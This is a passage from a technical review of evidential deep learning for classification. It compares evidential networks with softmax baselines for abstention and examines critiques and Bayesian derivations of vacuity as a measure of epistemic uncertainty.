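The ordinary softmax network with an entropy threshold did best at both targets. At 99.9%, it correctly answered about seven more recordings per hundred than the evidential networks trained with the averaged losses and the KL penalty. Results at this target vary a lot between runs because it allows only one error per thousand answers, so a few confident mistakes can move the threshold a long way. Twice the standard deviation was 2.4 points for softmax and 5.8 for averaged cross-entropy with KL. Even so, a seven-point gap between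 averages of five runs is unlikely to be chance. At 99%, the differences were much smaller.

The plug-in losses did about as well as the averaged ones, so the averaging seems to contribute little to abstention here.

Vacuity never clearly beat entropy. In several evidential networks the two scores gave almost identical results because they accepted nearly the same recordings, as one would expect if almost all the evidence goes to a single class. Where the scores differed, vacuity did worse, sometimes by a wide margin.

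Hayta and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty mainly affects how useful vacuity is. Adding it to softmax training raised the vacuity result at the 99.9% target from 62.0 to 80.4 but lowered the entropy result from 88.4 to 84.5, so a user who could choose either score would have done better without the penalty. Vacuity can also be useful without the penalty. According to the paper's list of settings, the plug-in evidential networks had no KL penalty, and their vacuity worked as well as their entropy.

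The penalty's weight was due to reach 1 after 400 or 600 epochs, but training stopped at 200, so the penalty never reached full strength. This may have kept the evidential networks from the collapse that Pandey and Yu saw with 100 classes. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the test recordings, so every figure in the table is somewhat better than a user could expect. All the methods had this advantage, so it probably does not explain their ranking.

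### Photographs, skin images and synthetic data

Shen and colleagues measured how well nine evidential methods ranked wrong predictions as less certain than correct ones on photographs. They included no ordinary softmax classifier and did not use vacuity as a score, so their results cannot show whether evidential training helps. The results are more useful for choosing between entropy and the largest expected probability as the score. The table shows some of the results for CIFAR-100.

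| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, largest expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidential method | 62.9% | 0.845 | 0.849 |
| I-EDL | 55.9% | 0.858 | 0.861 |
| Prior network | 57.9% | 0.808 | 0.818 |
| Posterior network | 58.0% | 0.816 | 0.826 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 65.4% | 0.832 | 0.857 |

The largest expected probability did better than entropy for all nine methods on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 the two were nearly equal, and the original method had an AUROC of 0.897 with either. Entropy probably did worse on CIFAR-100 because it also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. With 100 classes there are many ways to divide it, and most have little to do with whether the top label is right.

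Shen and colleagues propose bootstrap distillation. They train 100 softmax networks, each on a different random 80% of the training data, and then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their answers. The distilled network has a slightly lower AUROC than I-EDL but makes almost ten fewer mistakes per hundred images, so it would probably be better for abstention.

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki skip the evidential network altogether. They train an ensemble of softmax networks and fit a Dirichlet distribution to its outputs for each input. If the networks give class $k$ a mean probability of $\mu_k$ with a variance of $\sigma_k^2$, the formula for the variance of a Dirichlet distribution can be solved for the strength:

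$$S = \frac{\mu_k(1-\mu_k)}{\sigma_k^2} - 1$$

Averaging this estimate over the classes gives $S$, and each $\alpha_k$ is then set to $\mu_k S$. With a mean of 0.8, $S$ is 15 if the standard deviation is 0.1 and 3 if it is 0.2. Here $S$ measures how much the networks agree, so it does not depend on carefully balancing the terms of an evidential loss.

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki compared an ensemble of 50 networks with two single evidential networks on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images in seven classes. Each classifier abstained when its total variance was high. The researchers set the threshold to give a 10% error rate on held-out images, as a user would have to, and then applied it to 1,002 test images.

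| Classifier | Accuracy without abstention | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, averaged cross-entropy | 76% | 634 | 579 | 55 |
| Evidential, squared error, exponential activation | 75% | 559 | 511 | 48 |
| Dirichlet distribution from 50 softmax networks | 80% | 701 | 630 | 71 |

The actual error rates were 8.7%, 8.6% and 10.1%, about as accurate as one can expect from roughly a thousand held-out images. The ensemble answered more images correctly, but part of its lead comes from a less strict threshold. It gave 67 more answers than the first evidential network, and 16 of those were wrong. It also used 50 networks instead of one.

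A single softmax network would be a better comparison, but the table doesn't include one. The paper reports results for 50 separate softmax networks on "a medical dataset" that it does not name. These networks differed only in their random starting points, and answered between 56% and 69% of the inputs at an error rate of 10%. If the dataset was the same set of skin images, the two evidential networks, with coverages of 56% and 63%, fell within this range. In any case, a difference of a few points between two single networks could easily come from their random starting points.

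Abstention also helped the rare skin conditions less than the overall rise in accuracy suggests. The evidential network with averaged cross-entropy went from 76% accuracy to 91% on the images it answered. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and here weights every class equally, rose only from 0.40 to 0.43, so most of the accuracy gain must have come from the common classes.

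In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested six methods on artificial data for which they knew the true probabilities. Each data point lay on a plane and belonged to one of two overlapping classes. The methods estimated the probability of each class and the uncertainty of that estimate. Four were neural methods, including the original evidential method and an ensemble, and two were Bayesian methods without a neural network. All six gave reasonably accurate probabilities where training points were common.

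The study did not test abstention, but one of its findings is directly relevant. For all six methods, the uncertainty was roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. With two classes, this quantity depends only on the larger of the two probabilities, so ranking inputs by uncertainty would give nearly the same order as ranking them by that probability. A separate uncertainty output would therefore add almost nothing to the decision to abstain.

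An evidential network may fail to abstain on inputs far from the training data. Grefsrud and colleagues placed test points 700 to 1,000 units from the centre, while most training points lay within about 30. The evidential network's uncertainty there was close to zero, so it would have answered with confidence. The two Bayesian methods were more uncertain there, though one behaved erratically.

None of these comparisons shows that evidential training improves abstention on familiar inputs. In the most direct one, on spoken commands, it made abstention slightly worse. Yoon and Kim's results on ambiguous digits suggest the same. The error rates of evidential networks fall a great deal as they answer less, but an ordinary classifier can achieve this too, with simpler training. The case for the evidential method therefore has to depend on its performance on unfamiliar or altered inputs, or on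 the value of knowing why the classifier abstained.

### When some errors cost more than others

A single threshold treats all mistakes alike, which is often wrong in medicine. Suppose a classifier labels skin images as benign or malignant. Missing a malignant case costs 50, a false alarm costs 2, and sending the image to a specialist costs 1. If the expected probability of "malignant" is $q$, the average costs are

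$$\text{answer "benign"}: 50q, \qquad \text{answer "malignant"}: 2(1-q), \qquad \text{abstain}: 1$$

The best choice is to answer "benign" if $q$ is below 2%, "malignant" if it is above 50%, and to abstain in between. No single threshold on confidence can produce this result, because an image that is benign with a probability of 0.9 goes to the specialist, while one that is malignant with a probability of 0.6 gets a label.

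This rule works as well with softmax probabilities as with expected probabilities, but vacuity allows a more cautious version. Suppose the network has about 65 units of evidence for "benign" and none for "malignant". Vacuity is then 0.03 and the expected probability of "malignant" is 0.015, so the ordinary rule answers "benign". This probability comes from dividing the vacuity equally between the two classes. If all of the vacuity went to "malignant", the probability would be 0.03 and the expected loss from answering "benign" would be 1.5. A user who wants to guard against the worst case would therefore abstain.

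### Abstaining with a reason

The cautious rule replaces one list of probabilities with a set of lists, called a credal set. For a single evidential output, this set contains every list that can be made by dividing the vacuity among the classes, in any proportions, and adding each share to that class's belief. The entropies of these lists can supply a reason to abstain. The lowest entropy measures the uncertainty that remains however the vacuity is divided, and the gap between the lowest and highest entropy measures how much the uncertainty depends on that division.

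The table applies this to a ten-class digit network, where the highest possible entropy is $\ln 10 = 2.30$.

| Evidence | Lowest entropy | Gap to the highest |
|---|---|---|
| 90 for 4 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 45 for 4, 45 for 9 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| None | 0 | 2.30 |

With limits of 0.5 on the lowest entropy and 1 on the gap, the classifier would answer "4" for the first output. It would abstain on the second because two digits fit, and on the third because it lacks evidence. The user could then ask the writer which digit the second image was meant to show, and check whether the third shows a digit at all.

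*Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, by Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), develops this idea with a set of evidential predictions instead of a single one. Their classifier abstains if its epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty is too high, and reports which caused the abstention. Otherwise it returns a set of labels.

The stated reason for abstaining can be wrong if the network's evidence is unreliable. At full strength, the 2018 loss rewards a network for outputting less evidence when it is shown the figure that could be a 4 or a 9, so a credal rule would wrongly attribute the abstention to a lack of knowledge.

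### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a general method for turning any classifier's scores into sets of labels that contain the correct one with a chosen probability. With an evidential classifier, it can work as follows. For each of 999 labelled held-out images, compute one minus the expected probability of the correct label. Sort these numbers from smallest to largest and call the 950th $q$. For a new image, return every label for which

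$$1 - \hat p_k \le q$$

If the new image and the held-out images come from the same source, the set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 95%. This is because the new image's number is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 positions in the combined order, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. The guarantee holds even if the evidence isn't meaningful, although poor evidence leads to larger or less useful sets.

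The classifier can answer when the set contains exactly one label and abstain otherwise. Suppose $q$ is 0.7, so a label needs an expected probability of at least 0.3 to be included. With 90 units of evidence for 4, the set is {4}. With 45 units each for 4 and 9, it is {4, 9}, which is appropriate for an ambiguous figure. With no evidence, every digit has an expected probability of 0.1 and the set is empty. If $q$ were 0.92, this last set would contain all ten digits, and the other two would stay the same. An empty set and a full set both mean that the network could not narrow down the options.

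The 95% applies to all the sets together, so the single labels that the user acts on can be wrong more than 5% of the time. Suppose 400 of 1,000 images get a set of all ten digits, which is always right, and the other 600 get one label each. If 950 of the 1,000 sets are right, then 550 of the 600 single labels are right, an error rate of 8.3%. A user who needs a limit on errors among the answers should set the threshold for that error rate directly.

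The guarantee also fails when the inputs change. If the input to a digit classifier is the letter K, no set of digits can contain the right label, so the only appropriate output is the empty set. Whether the classifier returns it depends on how much evidence the network produces for the digits.

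## What the amount of evidence measures

Nothing in the usual evidential losses makes total evidence increase with the amount of training data. Yet reading low total evidence as "I do not know" assumes that the total reflects how much the network has learned. If it did, a network trained on 60,000 digits should assign more total evidence to a clearly written 4 than the same network trained on 600. Several critics have concluded that vacuity, which is high when total evidence is low, does not measure epistemic uncertainty.

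### Ten tosses or a thousand

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) raised the objection in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, using the example of a coin. There is only one input, so a classifier needs one Dirichlet distribution, over the probabilities of heads and tails. Suppose 60% of the tosses come up heads. Someone who starts from the uniform distribution and applies Bayes' rule adds 1 to the parameter for whichever side comes up on each toss, so vacuity after $N$ tosses is $2/(N+2)$.

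An evidential loss is an average over the training examples. Six heads in ten tosses and 600 in a thousand give the same average loss for any output, so the same output is best for both. The table uses the averaged cross-entropy with a penalty on the whole Dirichlet distribution. With this loss, the best total evidence is always $1/\lambda$.

| Tosses, 60% heads | Vacuity by Bayes' rule | Vacuity, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Vacuity, no penalty |
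|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.17 | approaches 0 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.17 | approaches 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.17 | approaches 0 |

With $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss agrees with Bayes' rule after ten tosses, but only by coincidence. Without a penalty, the best output is complete certainty that the probability of heads is 0.6, even after ten tosses. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which applies to any convex loss $\ell$, including squared error and cross-entropy:

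$$\ell(\mathbb{E}[p]) \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(p)]$$

Spreading belief over several values of $p$ never costs less than putting it all on their average, so training always favours a narrower distribution.

Bengs and colleagues set two minimum requirements for a loss. First, expected uncertainty should never rise as the sample grows, and should fall at some point. Second, with unlimited data, the distribution should shrink to a single point at the true probabilities. They argued that a large regularisation weight violates the second requirement, and that a very small one violates the first by making complete certainty the best output at every sample size.

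Shen and colleagues found an error in the proofs of both claims. The proofs set the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point to zero, but for a continuous distribution it is minus infinity. The penalty for complete certainty is therefore infinite, so any positive $\lambda$ rules it out and the claim about small weights is wrong. But the correction strengthens the objection. For every positive $\lambda$, not only large ones, the best distribution keeps a fixed width however much data there is, which violates the second requirement.

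In a simulation in the 2022 paper, Bengs and colleagues computed the best distribution for samples of 10 to 100,000 tosses and measured its entropy on a scale from 0 for a single point to 9.97 for the uniform distribution. For a fair coin and $\lambda = 1$, entropy fell from 9.6 at 10 tosses to 3.2 at 100,000, although by the calculation above it should have levelled off.

The likely explanation is that the simulation counted the penalty once for the whole sample rather than once per toss. When $\lambda$ is at least 0.1, the results depend almost entirely on $N/\lambda$. For example, entropy is 6.53 both for 100 tosses with $\lambda = 0.1$ and for 10,000 tosses with $\lambda = 10$. A single penalty would produce this pattern because the data would gradually outweigh it, as data outweigh the prior in ordinary Bayesian inference.

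This suggests dividing the penalty by the number of examples, $N$. With $\lambda = 1/N$, the best evidence for the coin is exactly the count of heads and tails. Bengs and colleagues consider a weight that falls with $N$ but object that someone outside the learner would still be setting its uncertainty. For images, a more practical difficulty is that $N$ is the size of the whole training set, while ignorance about an oddly written 4 depends on how many similar figures the set contains. The density-informed method of Carlotti and colleagues tries to estimate the number of similar examples.

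### What labels can reveal

A better loss might solve the problem. Good losses exist for ordinary probabilities. A weather forecaster who is scored by squared error or cross-entropy does best on average by reporting the probability of rain that she believes. Statisticians call such a loss a strictly proper scoring rule. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any loss similarly rewards honest reporting of a distribution over probabilities.

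A small example shows why the answer is no. Two people are about to see one toss of a coin. The first knows nothing about the coin, and her belief is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (1, 1). The second has watched 98 tosses, half of them heads, so his parameters are (50, 50). Each must report a distribution $R$ and then pay $L(R, y)$, where $y$ is the result. Both expect to pay

$$\tfrac12 L(R, \text{heads}) + \tfrac12 L(R, \text{tails})$$

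The best report for one is therefore also the best report for the other, whatever the loss. No loss can make the first person strictly prefer (1, 1) and the second strictly prefer (50, 50). In general, for a belief $Q$ over lists of probabilities,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}\Big[\sum_k p_k\, L(R,k)\Big] = \sum_k \mathbb{E}_Q[p_k]\, L(R,k)$$

so the expected loss depends on the belief only through its average. The spread, which is supposed to express ignorance, drops out.

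The published theorem is the stronger statement that, under either of two sets of conditions, no loss is proper even in the weaker sense that an honest report never does worse than a dishonest one. This seems too strong. With two classes, the squared error of the expected probabilities meets the first set of conditions, and no report does better under this loss than an honest one. But every report with the same average does equally well, so the loss still gives no reason to report the spread honestly.

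Bengs and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data, which contains labels, whereas accurately estimating a distribution over probabilities would require a sample of probabilities. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and start from a prior. Shen and colleagues point out that this result covers only losses computed from labels. If someone can construct a suitable target distribution, a network can learn to match it directly.

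### Rising accuracy, constant uncertainty

These arguments concern the best possible output, which a real network may never reach. Sample size could still affect the evidence indirectly, for instance if a network trained on more data learns better features. Shen and colleagues therefore trained evidential classifiers on samples of different sizes and tested each on the same held-out data.

They measured epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, which is the entropy of the expected probabilities minus the average entropy of the lists that the Dirichlet distribution describes:

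$$I = H(\hat p) - \mathbb{E}[H(p)]$$

Mutual information is zero if the distribution puts all its weight on a single list of class probabilities, and it grows as the lists disagree. As the training set grew, accuracy rose, but the average mutual information stayed almost constant. The networks had learned more, but their evidence did not reflect it. Shen and colleagues found similar behaviour on artificial points in a plane.

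The second term in the formula, $\mathbb{E}[H(p)]$, is a common measure of aleatoric uncertainty. It should depend only on how random the labels are, but in these experiments it changed with $\lambda$. For a fair coin, whose true entropy is $\ln 2 = 0.69$, the fixed-total formula gives best parameters of (1.5, 1.5) when $\lambda = 1$, so aleatoric uncertainty is 0.55 and epistemic is 0.14. When $\lambda = 0.01$, the best parameters are (51, 51), and the values are 0.69 and 0.005. The total is the same in both cases, so $\lambda$ changes only the split between the two kinds of uncertainty.

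The 2018 loss does not fix the total, but more examples with the same mix of labels leave its best output unchanged too.

### Retraining as a yardstick

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reference distribution for what an evidential network should output. It is the distribution of predictions we would get by repeatedly drawing a new training set of the same size from the same source, training an ordinary classifier on it, and recording its probabilities for a given input. If those probabilities vary widely, a training set of that size does not determine the answer, and the evidential network should output a wide Dirichlet distribution.

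Nobody can do this for a real task with only one training set, so Jürgens and colleagues used an artificial one. Each input is a number $x$ between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of class 1 is

$$\theta(x) = 0.5 + 0.4 \sin(2\pi x)$$

The probability $\theta(x)$ ranges from 0.5 to 0.9, so most labels are quite random and the curve is hard to estimate from a small sample. The researchers retrained an ordinary network on 100 fresh samples at each of three sizes: 100, 500 and 1,000 points. They then trained evidential networks with the same hidden layers and compared the 95% ranges for $\theta(x)$, including at inputs between 0.5 and 1, where there was no training data.

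With the averaged loss and no penalty, the evidential ranges were very narrow. The Dirichlet parameters were still growing at the end of a longer run of 15,000 passes through the data, so how certain such a network appears depends partly on when training stops. A penalty with $\lambda = 0.01$ widened the ranges, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there was no data. Jürgens and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5, and none brought the ranges close to the reference.

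The plug-in loss depends only on the expected probabilities, so it is the same for parameters of (2, 2) and (50, 50). Among 40 networks trained on the same 1,000 points from different random starts, the parameters varied widely. Adding 1 to the evidence narrows the range of possible parameters for clear inputs. With two classes, an expected probability of 0.95 requires a strength of at least 20. But this minimum depends on how confident the prediction is, not on the number of examples behind it.

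The reference distribution is also an imperfect standard. It depends on the network and the training procedure, and Jürgens and colleagues do not claim that it is the true epistemic uncertainty. It measures only how much retrained networks disagree, so if they all make the same mistake, it is narrow and wrong.

### An uncertainty budget

Jürgens and colleagues explain the role of the penalty by rewriting the training problem. Minimising a fit term plus $\lambda$ times a penalty is equivalent, under suitable conditions, to

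$$\text{minimise } \sum_i L_{\text{fit}}(x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \mathrm{KL}_i \le c$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_i$ measures how far the output for training input $x_i$ is from the uniform distribution, and $\lambda$ determines $c$. Narrow distributions have a large divergence, so $c$ limits how narrow the outputs can be in total. The fit term pushes against this limit. The user thus fixes an "uncertainty budget" for the whole training set, and the network only decides how to share it out.

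The relative amounts of evidence a network gives different inputs may still be informative. Suppose a network gives photographs of house numbers a tenth as much evidence as it gives familiar photographs. A threshold can separate the two groups whether the typical totals are 30 and 300 or 3,000 and 30,000. Jürgens and colleagues think this is probably why evidential methods do well at detecting unfamiliar inputs, a task that needs only a ranking. They suggest the scores may estimate how common an input's features were in training, but say this needs more research.

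The budget does not explain that ranking by itself, because its sum runs only over training inputs, and house numbers are not among them.

Some researchers accept the criticism and use the method anyway. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from users' clicks, treats evidential learning as a useful heuristic, not an exact measure of epistemic uncertainty. As safeguards, it adds a penalty that spreads belief over several explanations of the clicks, and it stops training early. This is reasonable if someone checks the resulting scores on the task at hand, but it does not give a meaning to a particular vacuity such as 0.3.

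### Evidence as an energy score

Shen and colleagues offer a different account of what the total does. They compare evidential training with a method from 2020 that detects unfamiliar inputs by their energy, which for logits $z_k$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Training with the energy method lowers the energy of familiar inputs and raises the energy of outside examples, while cross-entropy keeps the class probabilities accurate. If an evidential network uses $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, the energy is $-\log S$, so higher strength means lower energy. For ten classes and a target total evidence of 100, a prior network is trained toward energies of about −4.7 on familiar inputs and −2.3 on outside examples. The energy method has targets of the same kind, but they are not described as knowledge and ignorance.

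The match is closest for prior networks, because they also train on out-of-distribution examples. Other evidential losses train the total evidence to be large on familiar inputs, without training it to be small on unfamiliar ones.

An experiment by Shen and colleagues supports this reading. They trained evidential classifiers on CIFAR-10 with values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 down to 0.0001, and measured how well the classifiers detected four collections of unfamiliar images. Smaller values gave better detection on average. By the fixed-total formula, this range of $\lambda$ corresponds to target total evidence from 10 to 10,000, or vacuity on familiar images from 0.5 down to 0.001. The best detectors were therefore trained toward almost zero vacuity on every familiar image, even an ambiguous one. This result is expected if the aim is a wide gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but hard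 to explain if vacuity accurately measures ignorance.

In another test, they removed the Dirichlet distribution from the loss. The replacement simply pulls the logarithms of the outputs towards fixed targets:

$$L = \sum_k \big(\log \alpha_k - \log(1 + \nu y_k)\big)^2$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and $\nu = 1/\lambda$. The classifiers detected unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs about as well as they did with the original losses. So the theory of evidence may have suggested a useful kind of training target, but the target doesn't seem to work because of the calculation with distributions over probabilities.

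### What the Bayesian derivations establish

Defenders of the method can reply that its loss has a Bayesian meaning. Two papers from 2026 derive the loss from variational inference, which approximates a difficult distribution with the closest member of a simpler family. The papers agree on almost all of the mathematics but disagree about what it implies about vacuity.

Carlotti and colleagues start from a model in which every training image $i$ has its own unknown list of class probabilities $p_i$. Before seeing the label, every list is equally likely. The label is one draw from $p_i$, so Bayes' rule adds a single unit to the parameter for the labelled class. A tempered likelihood raises the probability of the label to a power $\nu$, called the temperature, which has the same effect as counting the label $\nu$ times. The Dirichlet parameters for image $i$ are then

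$$\alpha_k = 1 + \nu y_k$$

A network has no label for a new image, so training fits one function of the pixels to all these target distributions at once. Carlotti and colleagues prove that minimising the total KL divergence between the network's outputs and these targets is the same as minimising the averaged cross-entropy with a full penalty and $\lambda = 1/\nu$.

The derivation also shows why evidence does not accumulate across images. In this model, each image has its own unknown class probabilities, and one image gives no information about another's. Exact Bayesian inference would therefore give a new image a probability of $1/K$ for every class, even after a million labelled examples. The network generalises from one image of a 4 to another only through its shared weights. A hundred similar 4s do not add up to a hundred units of evidence, because each has the same target of $\nu$.

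If the network fits its targets exactly, vacuity is

$$u = \frac{K}{K + \nu}$$

at every training input, and the same value is optimal with unlimited data. Carlotti and colleagues conclude that training learns only the label probabilities, while the user imposes the uncertainty through the temperature.

Liu and colleagues derive the same loss but defend vacuity as a measure of distributional uncertainty. In a full Bayesian treatment there are three sources of uncertainty about a label: chance in the label itself, the spread of possible class probabilities for the input, and doubt about the network's weights. An evidential classifier keeps only one set of weights, which removes the last source. Liu and colleagues argue that vacuity measures the second. As evidence for this, they show that when the strength is large

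$$I \approx \frac{K-1}{2S}$$

so mutual information and vacuity are both proportional to $1/S$. For three classes and a strength of 150, the approximation gives 0.0067. With no evidence at all it is less accurate, at 0.33 against a true value of 0.27.

This result connects two measures of the spread of the same Dirichlet distribution, but it does not show that the spread is correct. A network could still have a high strength and a low mutual information on an image unlike any in its training data. Liu and colleagues also accept that evidential uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data. They are therefore defending a narrower claim, that low evidence means something close to uncertainty about the input's class probabilities rather than a shortage of training examples. Only experiments can test this claim on unfamiliar images, because the derivation covers only training inputs.

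Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, use a similar derivation to change the method. They object that the 2018 penalty leaves evidence for the labelled class unrestricted, so a network can lower its loss by inflating its features and weights, and may then assign a large amount of evidence even to random noise. Their penalty covers all the classes. They also replace the last layer with one that compares the direction of the feature vector $h$ with a learned direction $r_k$ for each class:

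$$e_k = \log\big(1 + \exp[\gamma(\cos(h, r_k) - m)]\big)$$

A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the learned numbers $\gamma$ and $m$ limit the evidence. If $\gamma$ were 10 and $m$ were 0.5, no class could receive more than about 5 units of evidence, however large the features became.

Tang and colleagues report that their method detects unfamiliar inputs better than earlier evidential methods. Limiting the evidence is a sensible protection against inputs that merely produce large features, but it does not resolve the sample-size objection. The penalty still applies once per example, so nothing in the loss makes the evidence grow with the number of examples.

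### Learning from many networks

Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to using a single set of weights, because one trained network contains no information about what other networks might have learned from similar data. They propose bootstrap distillation, the method that did well at ranking errors in the previous section.

Its 100 ordinary networks, each trained on a random 80% of the data, give 100 lists of probabilities $p^{(1)}(x), \dots, p^{(100)}(x)$ for every training input. The evidential network then learns Dirichlet parameters that make these lists likely:

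$$L = -\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{100} \log D\big(p^{(j)}(x_i) \mid \alpha(x_i)\big)$$

The targets are now probabilities instead of labels, which provides what was missing according to the scoring-rule argument. If the networks predict similar probabilities for an image, the best Dirichlet distribution is narrow.

More data should make the networks' predicted probabilities agree more closely. If four times as much data halves the standard deviation of these probabilities, the strength of the matching Dirichlet distribution roughly quadruples. In the experiments, the epistemic uncertainty of the distilled network fell steadily as the training set grew, unlike that of the other evidential methods.

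Although the strength grows with the data, its scale may still be wrong. Any two of the 80% samples share most of their images, so the networks differ less than they would if each had fresh data. For a simple average, the standard deviation across such samples is only half of what fresh samples of the full size would give, which makes the matching strength about four times too high. This factor may differ for neural networks, which are more complicated than averages and vary somewhat with their random starting points.

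The gains in detecting unfamiliar images depend on the task. The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with mutual information as the score. Ensemble distillation is an older version in which the 100 networks are all trained on the full training set and differ only because of randomness in training.

| Method | House numbers | Clothing | Other photographs | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
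| Original evidential method | 0.962 | 0.903 | 0.863 | 0.987 |
| Averaged cross-entropy, full penalty | 0.975 | 0.936 | 0.874 | 0.988 |
| Ensemble distillation | 0.958 | 0.927 | 0.890 | 0.957 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 0.972 | 0.944 | 0.896 | 0.982 |

Here, the averaged cross-entropy with a full penalty detects unfamiliar images nearly as well as bootstrap distillation, although its uncertainty does not respond to sample size. The differences were larger on CIFAR-100, where ensemble distillation scored between 0.68 and 0.80 on the four collections and the original method scored between 0.51 and 0.75. The source of the variation also matters. A third version, which imitated one network with some of its units switched off at random, had an AUROC of 0.32 for corrupted CIFAR-100 images, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

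Most of the extra computation is in training. The method requires training 100 networks before the evidential one, and detection improved as that number rose from 5 to 100, especially on CIFAR-100. Once trained, the evidential network needs only one run to process a new input, whereas an ensemble would need 100.

That saving has a drawback for unfamiliar inputs. The 100 networks might disagree strongly about the letter K, and a user who ran them all would see it. But the distillation loss is a sum over training images, so the evidential network learns only how much the 100 networks disagree about digits. Its output for the K is again an extrapolation.
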